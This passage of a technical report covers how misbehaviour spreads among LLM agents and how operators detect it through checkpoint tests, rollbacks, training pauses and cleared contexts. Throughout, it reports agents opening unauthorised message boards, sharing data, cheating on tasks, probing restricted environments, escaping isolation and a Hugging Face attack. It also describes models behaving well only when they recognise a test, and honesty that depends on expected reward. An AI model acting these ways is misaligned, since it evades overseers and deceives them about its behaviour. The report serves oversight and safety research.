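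*How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) found a different pattern when it followed alarm through simulated crowds during an evacuation. A standard epidemic model, in which agents that recover can catch the alarm again, fitted the results well, and adding a threshold for the number of alarmed neighbours did not improve the fit. Alarm may spread more easily than a doubtful factual claim. Banerjee and Moghaddas also used two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and told the agents exactly how many peers agreed. It is unclear which result would apply to large models working on long tasks, so operators should check their own logs to see whether adoption becomes more likely with each additional source.

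In the model, a behaviour that agents can adopt again after recovering settles at a constant share of the group, $1 - 1/R$, whenever $R$ is above 1. For the evacuation result, with an $R$ of 3.2, that share is 69 percent. Resetting individual agents at that result's recovery rate would keep the behaviour at that level indefinitely.

An average can hide the few sources that cause most of the spread. In the larger simulations of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, assistants affected early each passed the text to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. But 53 percent of affected assistants passed it to nobody, while the most prolific 20 percent caused 69 percent of the transmissions. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), an analysis of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, argues that contacts there are so uneven that there may be no minimum level below which information stops spreading. It infers this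 from the shape of the network, and could not fully verify how independently the agents were acting. Still, restricting one widely read file could reduce spread more than a uniform limit that lowers the average.

Groups that mix different models need a separate estimate for each direction of contact. Suppose half the agents adopt the behaviour in 40 percent of contacts, the other half never adopt it, and agents read messages only from their own half. If each source has four contacts over its lifetime, the average $R$ is 0.8, but $R$ is 1.6 in the susceptible half, so the behaviour keeps spreading there. To account for this, Wu and colleagues put the estimates for each pair of models in a matrix and use its largest eigenvalue as $R$.

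The formula also assumes a steady supply of agents that haven't yet adopted the behaviour. In a group of 50, a post with an $R$ of 76.8 cannot produce more than 50 cases, and an agent that opens it ten times should count as one contact. In the simulations, $R$ fell below 1 as unaffected assistants ran out, which an operator might mistake for a successful intervention.

Finally, some cases may be independent discoveries, like the second board of 8 July. An agent on that board created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first. The earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came about eight hours after that, when an agent looked at a third mailbox and made its own. Counting all of these mailboxes as transmission would overstate $p$. Operators can partly correct for this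 by subtracting the rate at which agents with the same tasks show the behaviour without having read any source.

### How long operators have to respond

A deadline depends on how fast the number of affected agents is growing. If it doubles every $T$ hours, there are $N$ affected agents now, and the operator must act before there are $L$, the time left to make a decision is

$$t = T \log_2 \frac{L}{N} - a$$

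where $a$ is the time it takes to carry out the intervention. $L$ might be the number of sessions the staff can inspect, or the number of agents they can stop without losing other important work.

As a rough example, the July board had 53 agents posting after three hours. If one agent started it and growth was exponential, the number doubled 5.7 times, or once every 31 minutes. At that rate, an operator who noticed at three hours would have had about an hour and 40 minutes to act before the number reached 500. If cutting off access took an hour, the operator would have had 40 minutes to decide whether to do it.

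Growth then slowed. Wijk and colleagues counted 76 posting agents after six hours, whereas steady doubling would have produced about 2,800. The increase from 53 to 76 implies a doubling time of 5.8 hours, at which rate the number would reach the limit of 500 nearly 16 hours later. Relying on that estimate would have been risky, because many more agents joined the board when OpenAI launched further batches on 10 and 11 July. Operators should therefore track the share of running agents affected as well as the number, and recalculate the estimate before launching more.

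Agents already in contact may also take up a new behaviour much faster than the group grows. On 11 July, participation in the attack on Hugging Face rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent. The board's growth rate would not have predicted this, so each new behaviour needs its own estimate of how fast it spreads.

Estimates of the rate of spread from a few hours of data will often be wrong, but waiting for better ones can do more harm than acting on a rough figure. If the number of affected agents doubles every half hour, it will double eight times during the four hours an alert takes to reach someone with the authority to act. Ten affected agents would become 2,560, if that many were running.

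## Testing checkpoints during training

Developers save checkpoints throughout training, so an operator can test a model for unwanted behaviour long before running it in a large group. If a behaviour is developing in the weights, tests should show it becoming more common from one checkpoint to the next. But rare behaviour takes many runs to find, and a model can pass its tests while its behaviour is getting worse.

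### Setting up the tests

The operator first decides how often to save a checkpoint and how often to test one. Saving takes storage and testing takes computing time, so saving more frequently than testing often makes sense. Suppose the operator saves a checkpoint every 10 training steps (updates of the weights) and tests one every 80. If the model passes at step 100 and fails at step 180, testing the checkpoint from step 140 narrows the range to 40 steps, and two more tests narrow it to 10. This search works only if the behaviour persists once it appears.

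At each tested checkpoint, the operator runs a fixed set of tests and some open-ended group runs. The fixed tests use the same tasks, instructions, software and scoring every time, so a change in the results should come from the weights. In a group run, several agents built on the same checkpoint work in parallel with access to a shared data store, and nobody tells them to communicate. Some of their tasks should be impossible, since the agents on OpenAI's message boards mostly discussed tasks that no model had solved. Reviewers then read the logs for anything the fixed tests don't cover.

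OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a related exercise in which teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their environment or contact agents they should be isolated from. This shows whether the barriers hold when models deliberately attack them, while an open-ended run shows whether agents would try any of these things without being asked.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the last accepted one can miss a slow change. If the operator accepts any rise of up to one percentage point, 20 checkpoints in a row could pass while the rate climbs from 1 to 21 percent. Also comparing each one with a copy from before the training began would catch this.

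Even a clear rise may not come from the part of training the operator suspects. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), one model lied more after training that rewarded it for cheating on its tasks. But lying also rose after training on ordinary bug-fixing tasks that nobody had designed to be easy to cheat on. To find out whether the suspect material caused the rise, the operator needs a control run, which trains a second copy of the model in the same way but without that material.

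The operator should also decide beforehand which results will stop the training, because people may be tempted to explain away a bad result after weeks of expensive work. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff found agents using an improvised message board and had to judge how serious it was. As far as OpenAI's report shows, they had no preset rule for when to stop.

### How many runs it takes

If a behaviour appears in a fraction $r$ of runs, the chance of missing it in all of $n$ independent runs is $(1-r)^n$. To see it at least once with 95 percent probability, the operator needs

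$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

runs. That is about 3,000 for a behaviour that appears once in a thousand runs. With only 1,000 runs, the operator would miss it 37 percent of the time. A checkpoint that passed may therefore already have had the problem, and anyone planning to return to it should test it again with more runs.

Each test run for group behaviour requires a whole group of agents. If a behaviour appears in one in a thousand groups of 50 agents, finding it takes 3,000 groups, or 150,000 agent sessions, for a single checkpoint.

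Testing checkpoints with larger groups doesn't necessarily take more resources. Suppose, for illustration, that one agent in 10,000 would start a message board unprompted, and that each agent decides independently.

| Agents per group | Groups in which someone starts a board | Groups needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Total agent sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 600 | 30,000 |
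| 1,000 | 9.5% | 30 | 30,000 |

The total is the same in each row, so the operator may as well use larger groups, and can then also see what happens after the board appears. Some behaviour needs many agents at once. If adoption depends on how many peers have already adopted, as Banerjee and Moghaddas found, a behaviour might never spread in groups of five, however many of these groups the operator runs.

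Measuring an increase takes more runs than finding a single case. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the behaviour's rate from 2 to 4 percent, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, the operator needs about 1,140 runs at each checkpoint. Detecting a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent takes about 23,500 runs at each checkpoint. For rare and serious behaviour, treating any confirmed case as a failure is more practical than estimating the rate.

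Repeated testing also produces false alarms. With a 5 percent risk at each of 40 checkpoints, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87 percent. If the operator repeats every failed test with fresh runs and acts only when the second test also fails, that chance falls to about 10 percent. But a test with an 80 percent chance of catching a real change has only a 64 percent chance of catching it twice. The operator could pause training during the second test if the behaviour is severe, and let it continue if the behaviour is minor.

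Data from reinforcement learning takes fewer resources to collect because training already generates huge numbers of runs, which automated monitors can read as training proceeds. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as running the monitored models, though this varies widely. Monitoring can only find behaviour that the training conditions allow, so it won't show how agents trained in complete isolation would act in a group.

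### When misalignment appears

A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. If the misalignment appears only after the model has learned the task, a developer could stop training in between and keep most of the benefit.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, looked for this gap in 12 openly available models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and a control copy on secure code, then repeated this with a different random seed, which changes the random choices made in training. They report saving a checkpoint every 5 steps over 40 steps, but the safe steps they list are all multiples of 4. At each checkpoint, they measured how well the model had learned to write insecure code. They also had it complete neutral sentences, such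 as one about being betrayed by a trusted person, and another model scored the completions for alignment from 0 to 10.

Only two models became misaligned with both seeds, and three others did so with one. For each affected run, the table gives the last safe step out of 40 and, in brackets, the share of the task the model had learned by then. A checkpoint counts as safe if its answers were not significantly worse than the control copy's.

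| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Step 24 (96.6%) | Step 12 (75.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Step 8 (93.3%) | Step 8 (100%) |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No significant misalignment | Step 28 (87.2%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | No significant misalignment | Step 32 (100%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | No significant misalignment | Step 36 (98.5%) |

On average, the models had learned 93 percent of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases, stopping training early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90 percent of task performance.

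Testing every 20 steps would have been too infrequent for DeepSeek-V3.1, which was already misaligned by its first test. A developer also cannot reuse a stopping point from an earlier run, because Qwen3-235B stayed safe twice as long with one seed as with the other on the same training examples.

Whether a checkpoint counted as safe also depended on how precise the measurements were. With one seed, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base finished 1.34 points worse than its control copy, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the run did not count as misaligned. Qwen3-235B counted as misaligned with a difference of only 1.02 points. Under this rule, a less precise test passes more checkpoints. A safer rule would require evidence that any difference is smaller than a limit set in advance.

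Some of the safe checkpoints may also have been closer to misalignment than they looked. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to draw out bad behaviour, the early copy of DeepSeek-V3.1 got worse about as much as its control copy did, but the early copy of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned one. The Qwen result resembles trained readiness, so checkpoint tests should include affected contexts as well as clean ones.

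The gap between learning the task and becoming misaligned may be smaller in other kinds of training. When the researchers used medical material instead of code, stopping early avoided a broader loss of truthfulness in 67 percent of cases, and misalignment was harder to separate from the task. In reinforcement learning, there may be no gap if the unwanted behaviour is what earns the reward. For example, an agent that gets answers from other agents through an improvised channel learns to score well and to break the rules at the same time.

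Many of these tests would be unnecessary if a signal inside the network marked the start of misalignment. Earlier research had suggested a sharp turn in the direction of the weight changes as such a signal. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for it while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. A spike appeared at about step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases. They concluded that such internal signals did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

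Their tests of behaviour were fragile too. Training on 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and more training on risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice did bring the misalignment back. An apparent improvement between two checkpoints could likewise come from a superficial feature of the training material.

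Rao and colleagues studied one model and tested its behaviour with only eight questions, so a reliable signal may still exist. Schreiber and Goldstein mention work by Fierro and Roger (2025) that detected misalignment from the direction of weight changes, though only in models of about 7 billion parameters. For now, a developer would be unwise to replace behavioural tests with such a signal. Both main studies trained single models on fixed examples and did not test interacting agents, so they don't show when group behaviour would appear.

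### A steady total can hide worse behaviour

There is little public evidence on communication between agents, and some of it comes from OpenAI's training records. In one training run, OpenAI saw a sharp rise in serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as agents sharing data they were not meant to share, but the overall rate stayed roughly constant.

OpenAI plotted the serious forms on an expanded scale, which suggests they were still a small part of the total. A test of the overall rate could therefore miss them.

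| Unauthorised communication per 10,000 runs | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 198 | 160 |
| Severe | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

A test of 1,000 runs would find about 20 cases at either checkpoint, so the operator would conclude that nothing had changed, even though severe cases had become 20 times as common. If reviewers graded each case by severity, the operator could see the difference without extra runs. A set of 1,000 runs has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one severe case at the late checkpoint, compared with 18 percent at the early one.

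Tests of related behaviour could also have given a warning. OpenAI found that cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the Hugging Face incident, and that during one of them agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. A developer tracking these behaviours would have had reason to look more closely at the messages, even with their total number unchanged. But OpenAI found these trends in retrospect, after improving its methods for this kind of behaviour, and its monitoring at the time might have missed them.

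OpenAI now plans to set thresholds during reinforcement learning according to the severity of the behaviour. The most serious behaviour would lead to immediate containment, and less serious behaviour to corrective measures during the current run or before the next one. OpenAI's August report does not specify which behaviours would lead to which response, or at what rates, so it is hard to judge how strict the thresholds are or whether they would have stopped the training in May.

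One way to apply the scheme to communication between agents would be the following, with invented thresholds.

| Finding at a checkpoint | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case of agents sharing credentials or helping each other past a security barrier | Stop the run and contain the model |
| Agents exchange answers in more than 1 in 1,000 runs | Pause, correct the training tasks or rewards, and test again |
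| Agents leave harmless notes for each other more often than at the starting checkpoint | Continue, and fix the cause before the next run |

A threshold is useful only if someone has the authority to enforce it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The Chinese financial journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that someone from outside the training team must write a dissent looking for weaknesses in the safety argument. The training team must respond, and any senior reviewer can veto the run.

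*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, who can receive checkpoints and training data when their work needs them. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine whether training gave models an incentive to undermine their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to leave confidential information out of its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they give less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

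### What a passing result leaves open

Even many runs can miss behaviour if each run is too short. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During one internal evaluation, it spent an hour looking for a way around restrictions on outside access and found one, whereas earlier models had given up. A test that ended after 30 minutes would probably have recorded only failed attempts. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions during long runs, so a model that follows a rule in a short test may break it later in a long run.

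Small trials can miss behaviour that appears only in larger models. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it trained and tested at a smaller scale. This precaution is sensible but relies on the smaller versions behaving like the large one. Among the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, misalignment appeared with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion parameters. A trial with a much smaller model from the same family could easily have shown no misalignment.

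Fixed tests also cover only the strategies their designers have thought of. A test for misuse of OpenAI's official collaboration tool would not have covered agents leaving notes in a package store. OpenAI acknowledges that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything. When its long-running model behaved in ways the existing tests had missed, the company paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in actual use. A developer that has kept old checkpoints can also run a new test on them to find out when the behaviour began.

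OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that look for failures. Using several methods makes it less likely that a blind spot in one will hide a behaviour, unless the model behaves well whenever it detects signs that it is being checked.

A model that recognises tests can distort the whole series of results. Suppose it recognises a fraction $a$ of test runs, misbehaving at a rate $r_T$ in those and $r_U$ in the rest. The measured rate is then

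$$r_{\text{measured}} = a\,r_T + (1-a)\,r_U$$

A model might misbehave in 1 percent of the tests it recognises as tests and 10 percent of the others. If it recognises one test in ten, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 9.1 percent. If it recognises eight in ten later in training, the measured rate falls to 2.8 percent. The operator would see misbehaviour drop by more than two-thirds, even though the model had only become better at recognising tests.

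*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) suggests that a model's behaviour can depend strongly on what it believes about its graders. The researchers took an early and a late checkpoint from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training, and trained copies of each on documents describing what graders reward. The late checkpoint lied in 87 percent of cases when the documents said that graders reward completing the task, but in only 9 percent when they said that graders reward honesty. The researchers treat this as some evidence that the model's honesty came to depend, during training, on what it expected to earn reward. An honesty test that the model can recognise as one could therefore give a very misleading result at a late checkpoint.

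Developers can measure how often models recognise that they are being tested and treat a high rate as a reason to stop. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends doing this with specific blocking thresholds. But recognition is hard to measure if the model does not mention it in its reasoning.

Tests can also look more like ordinary work. OpenAI rebuilt a small set of real internal tasks in which its long-running model had misbehaved, and ran them again with new safeguards. The model did not always attempt the same thing again, partly by chance and partly because the reconstructions were imperfect. One harmless replay is weak evidence, so the operator has to repeat each replay many times.

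## Rolling a model back to an earlier checkpoint

Rolling back after a failed test removes the learned behaviour from the weights, along with everything else the model has learned since the restored checkpoint. It doesn't change the data or reward that produced the behaviour, so a developer who resumes training without changing them may get the same behaviour again.

### From the failed test to the resumed run

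Suppose tests at step 1,000 of a training run show agents trading answers through an unapproved channel. The checkpoint from step 600 passes the same tests, and the one from step 700 fails. Returning to step 600 may not remove the behaviour, because it may already have been present but too rare for the tests to find. If the training logs show that a new batch of tasks was added at step 450, the last checkpoint before that is a safer choice, though it means discarding about 150 more steps of training than returning to step 600.

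Before discarding anything, the developer should test the checkpoints on either side of the failure, because models sometimes get worse and then recover. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, describes a model with 3.7 billion parameters whose scores fell at one checkpoint by about 28 percentage points on one benchmark and 15 on another. Both scores had recovered by the next checkpoint the team evaluated. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, did not spike at the time.

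The developer then restores the weights and the state of the training process, which should all have been saved at the same moment. The training state includes the optimiser's running averages of recent updates, the learning rate and the position in the training data. In reinforcement learning, it can also include stored experience and the model that assigns rewards. If the developer restores old weights but keeps the current optimiser state, the discarded training will still influence the direction of the first new updates. If the reward model has learned from the misbehaving agents' work since that checkpoint, restoring only the agents leaves that influence in place.

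Developers can also restore only the weights. The K2 Team began the second phase of training its largest model this way, discarding the optimiser state and raising the learning rate again over 1,000 steps.

Restoring the checkpoint exactly would give the model the same tasks and rewards as before, so the developer has to change something before training resumes. If agents could pass some tasks only by cheating, the developer can fix or remove those tasks. If the reward depended only on the final answer, the developer can penalise agents for getting it through a forbidden channel. But a penalty applies only to the cases a monitor catches, so it may also favour agents that use the channel less visibly. A short trial from the restored checkpoint, with and without the change, takes little compute and can test the change before the full run.

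The developer also has to find every model that descends from the discarded checkpoints. For its largest model, the K2 Team trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and trained the result further on demonstrations. If one specialist had learned a bad behaviour, rolling back that specialist alone would have left the behaviour in the merged model. The team would have had to merge the weights again, which takes a few minutes, and repeat the training on demonstrations, which took 8.6 days. Models trained on the bad model's output are harder to trace because they may share no weights with it. The developer also has to deal with the bad model's transcripts, since a later run could train on them.

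Finally, the developer clears the agents' contexts and shared files, which a rollback doesn't change, and resumes training. The developer should test more often around the step where the behaviour first appeared and keep testing well past it, because the behaviour may not return at the same step.

### Why the behaviour can return

How long a rollback lasts depends on whether the behaviour still earns more reward than the alternatives. Evolutionary game theory has a simple equation for how a successful strategy spreads, which can serve as a rough model of reinforcement learning:

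$$\frac{dp}{dt} = g\,p(1-p)$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that show the behaviour, $t$ is the number of training steps and $g$ is proportional to the extra reward the behaviour earns. The solution is

$$\ln\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} + g\,t$$

Suppose the behaviour grew from 0.1 to 20 percent of runs in 1,000 steps. If the developer returns to the 0.1 percent checkpoint and doesn't change the reward, the behaviour will be back at 20 percent after another 1,000 steps. Returning to a 0.01 percent checkpoint instead delays this by only about 420 steps, while halving the extra reward the behaviour earns delays it by 1,000.

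If the penalty for the behaviour exceeds its reward, $g$ is negative and the behaviour becomes rarer, even without a rollback. Reversing the sign of the old $g$ would cut the rate from 20 to 0.1 percent in 1,000 steps. So in this model the change of reward keeps the behaviour rare, and the rollback saves the time needed to train it away. In a real network, a better reason to roll back is that the network may retain a trained readiness to produce the penalised behaviour without ordinary tests detecting it.

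Training can also bring a behaviour back while the developer is actively suppressing it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on incorrect financial advice. Without any safeguard, this made the model give misaligned answers to 40 percent of unrelated test prompts. They compared the misaligned model with the original and found 20 internal features that they could shift one way to cause the misalignment and the other way to relieve it. They then trained the original model again with a penalty on those features:

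$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}}$$

The first term measures how badly the model fits the training examples. The second measures how far the 20 features have moved in the harmful direction from their values in the original model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After one pass through the 5,900 examples, a strong penalty cut misalignment from 40 to 2.8 percent, although 12 percent of the answers were now incoherent. A weaker penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93 percent across six subjects, with much less damage.

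When Ustaomeroglu and Qu kept training on the same examples, misalignment gradually returned, even under strong penalties. They suspected that the layers after the penalised one were compensating for the penalty, but misalignment also returned when they froze those layers. They then searched the relapsed model and found other features, in the same layer as the first 20, that could also steer misalignment. Penalising both sets kept misalignment lower. Continued training most likely restored the behaviour through internal mechanisms that the fixed penalty didn't cover.

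Ustaomeroglu and Qu used supervised training on fixed examples and did not roll back a model. Still, a developer who restores a checkpoint and resumes training on the same material has less protection than they had, because no penalty suppresses the behaviour. A developer who finds and removes the harmful material has an easier problem, because Ustaomeroglu and Qu deliberately kept it in.

### What a rollback costs

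*K2-Horizon* gives detailed figures for rollbacks, though the K2 Team was mostly responding to loss spikes, sudden jumps in the training loss, and not to misbehaviour. The first phase of training for its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, ran for 210,000 steps and 7.05 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The team rolled the model back 29 times in that phase. The deepest rollback discarded 4,217 steps:

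$$\frac{4{,}217}{210{,}000} \approx 2.0\% \qquad 0.0201 \times 7.05 \text{ trillion} \approx 142 \text{ billion tokens}$$

The computing cost is modest. The model uses about 23.6 billion of its parameters for each token, and training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so the discarded stretch took about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. If the team's Nvidia H200 processors ran at 40 percent of their peak speed, this took about 14,000 processor-hours, which would cost about $42,000 at an assumed $3 an hour.

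Rolling back misbehaviour will usually discard more training than rolling back a problem with the loss, because misbehaviour takes longer to notice. The K2 Team's monitor checked the loss every 30 minutes, whereas OpenAI's response to the message boards changed the model's weights only after more than two months. A developer who finds a problem that late may also find that the right checkpoint has been deleted. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one in every 5,000 steps. Returning to the nearest older checkpoint that was kept would discard up to about 5,000 extra steps, or 168 billion tokens. Keeping all 840 checkpoints from the first phase would have taken about 640 terabytes for the weights alone, compared with 32 terabytes for one in every 5,000 steps. It would take less storage to add only the checkpoints from just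 before each change of data or reward, which are the ones a developer is most likely to return to.

The habits of OpenAI's agents seem to come more from reinforcement learning than from the earlier training on text. For the K2 Team's largest model, all the training after the text stage took 13.3 days, including 4.7 days of reinforcement learning, so redoing it would have taken about two weeks. Companies that do much more reinforcement learning could lose more time by rolling back.

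A rollback that doesn't go back far enough can waste a lot of effort. Near step 199,555, the loss of the 375-billion-parameter model jumped from about 0.9 to about 18, and the run resumed from step 199,500. Of ten such attempts, six reached step 199,538, and five of those spiked again at almost the same place. The run got past the problem only after returning to step 196,000. The problem then reappeared later, and the run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times before a return to step 200,000 worked.

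The team deliberately set no limit on repeats, so that a string of failures would draw an engineer's attention. Loss spikes are numerical instabilities, and a habit may behave differently. A relapse into bad behaviour might also take hundreds of steps to show, which would make forty attempts impractical. Developers would be sensible to decide beforehand that after a second relapse they will go back further and look again for the cause.

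### Agents that trained together

If every agent in a group runs on the same model, restoring that model restores all of them. Groups of separately trained models are harder to roll back because each model has adapted to the others. If a developer restores only one, its partners are still adapted to its later version.

The table models a private code that is useful only to agents whose partners also use it. If a share $q$ of an agent's partners use the code, the agent's net reward for using it is $g = bq - c$, where $b$ is the benefit and $c$ the cost. The table assumes that ten agents all use the code before any rollback, that restored agents start without it, and that $b = 1$ and $c = 0.2$.

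| Agents restored | Partners still using the code, for a restored agent | Net reward for using it | What training does to a restored agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 9 of 9 | 0.80 | Teaches it the code again |
| 5 of 10 | 5 of 9 | 0.36 | Teaches it the code again, more slowly |
| 9 of 10 | 1 of 9 | −0.09 | Discourages the code |
| All 10 | 0 of 9 | −0.20 | Discourages the code |

For this kind of behaviour, restoring one agent is nearly useless, but restoring all of them can work even if the reward stays the same. If the behaviour earns an agent reward even when it acts alone, as fooling the program that scores its work does, restoring the whole group only delays the behaviour's return.

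The closest evidence is the pricing experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which newly paired sellers lost most of their extra profit but soon recovered much of it. The parallel is loose because no seller went back to an earlier table. Still, the result suggests that restoring one agent would also disrupt useful cooperation for a while, and that partners which keep their training can quickly revive an old pattern. Restoring every agent to the same step avoids grouping agents that never trained together, but it discards every agent's progress since then.

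*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to keep some of that progress by resetting agents on a schedule. The paper addresses language drift, in which agents that start with human language and then train together on a task gradually give words private meanings. In one task, one agent translated French into English and another translated that English into German. The reward depended on the German, so the English could turn into a code.

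In each round, the researchers copied an agent, trained the copy on the task, and had it produce examples. The original agent trained briefly on those examples, and the next round began with a copy of the updated original. The idea comes from research on how human languages evolve. A learner with limited exposure tends to pick up the regular parts of a language and miss the quirks, so brief imitation should pass on the useful skill and lose much of the private code. The method reduced drift and improved performance on the task, here and in a simpler signalling game. The reward that caused the drift was still in place, so the resets had to continue throughout training.

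### Correcting or withdrawing a model

A developer can also keep the current weights and train the behaviour away. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI took models that had become misaligned after narrow training and trained them further on harmless examples. A few hundred examples were enough to restore good behaviour. This takes far less retraining than a deep rollback and keeps everything else the model has learned.

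Corrective training is also less certain than a rollback, because it adds a change on top of the existing weights instead of restoring the earlier ones. In Rao and colleagues' experiment, for example, the apparent cure depended partly on the length of the answers. In Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment, the behaviour came back with new internal features, which a test for only the original ones would have missed. Corrective training makes most sense when the behaviour is minor or the last clean checkpoint is very old.

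If the model is already in use, the quickest remedy is to put the previous version back into service. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o after an update released on 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering and agreeable. The rollback began on 28 April and took about a day. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Its automated tests and trials with users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

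The withdrawal was fast because the previous version was intact and had been serving users days earlier. Withdrawing the update did not fix the reward, which could have produced the same flattery in the next one. Rolling back a group of agents would also require clearing their shared files.

### Pausing training

Pausing training leaves the model's weights as they are. It gives the developer time to find the cause of the behaviour and prevents further training from strengthening it. OpenAI paused training twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

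After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and held back its largest planned run for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figure.

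OpenAI required stronger isolation and wider monitoring before restarting, and it wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller runs before resuming the largest one. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI also changed the training, improving the models that assign rewards so that they would better detect and discourage unsafe behaviour. In a later test on the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol, without its product safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, while OpenAI says the newer Astra never tried. Astra's training differed from Sol's in many ways, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the new rewards. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI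 postponed a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, to have more time to meet its safety criteria.

The September pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* instead links the pause to agents that exceeded their instructions on US government websites. It reports that OpenAI would not resume until it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that the company expected to need more pauses.

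The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. During the pause, OpenAI moved training into offline environments, as its *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains, and had teams of agents attack the barriers. The agents found ways to escape and to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before restarting.

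In both cases OpenAI itself judged whether it had met the conditions. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found further vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a separate review, and had not verified the company's fixes. Their review doesn't show that the September repairs failed.

OpenAI's accounts describe new barriers and monitoring and, in August, new rewards, but they don't mention a return to earlier checkpoints. If a paused model had already learned to look for improvised channels, it still had that habit when training resumed. Better barriers would give it fewer chances to act on the habit, and changed rewards might gradually train it away.

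Anthropic paused at an earlier stage. In late November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) quotes him as saying that no safety incident had prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90.

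Delaying a training run before it starts discards no work and leaves no bad checkpoint to trace. But the company can't learn from the delay how the new model will behave, so the delay's value depends on what the company does with the time. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers to safety, monitoring and related work while smaller research runs continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

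## Clearing contexts, memories and shared files

Clearing erases what agents have written and leaves the model's weights as they are, which is the reverse of a rollback. An operator can clear anything from an agent's last few messages to every file the group shares. Clearing more leaves fewer places for a behaviour to persist, but it also erases more of the agents' useful work.

### Four depths of clearing

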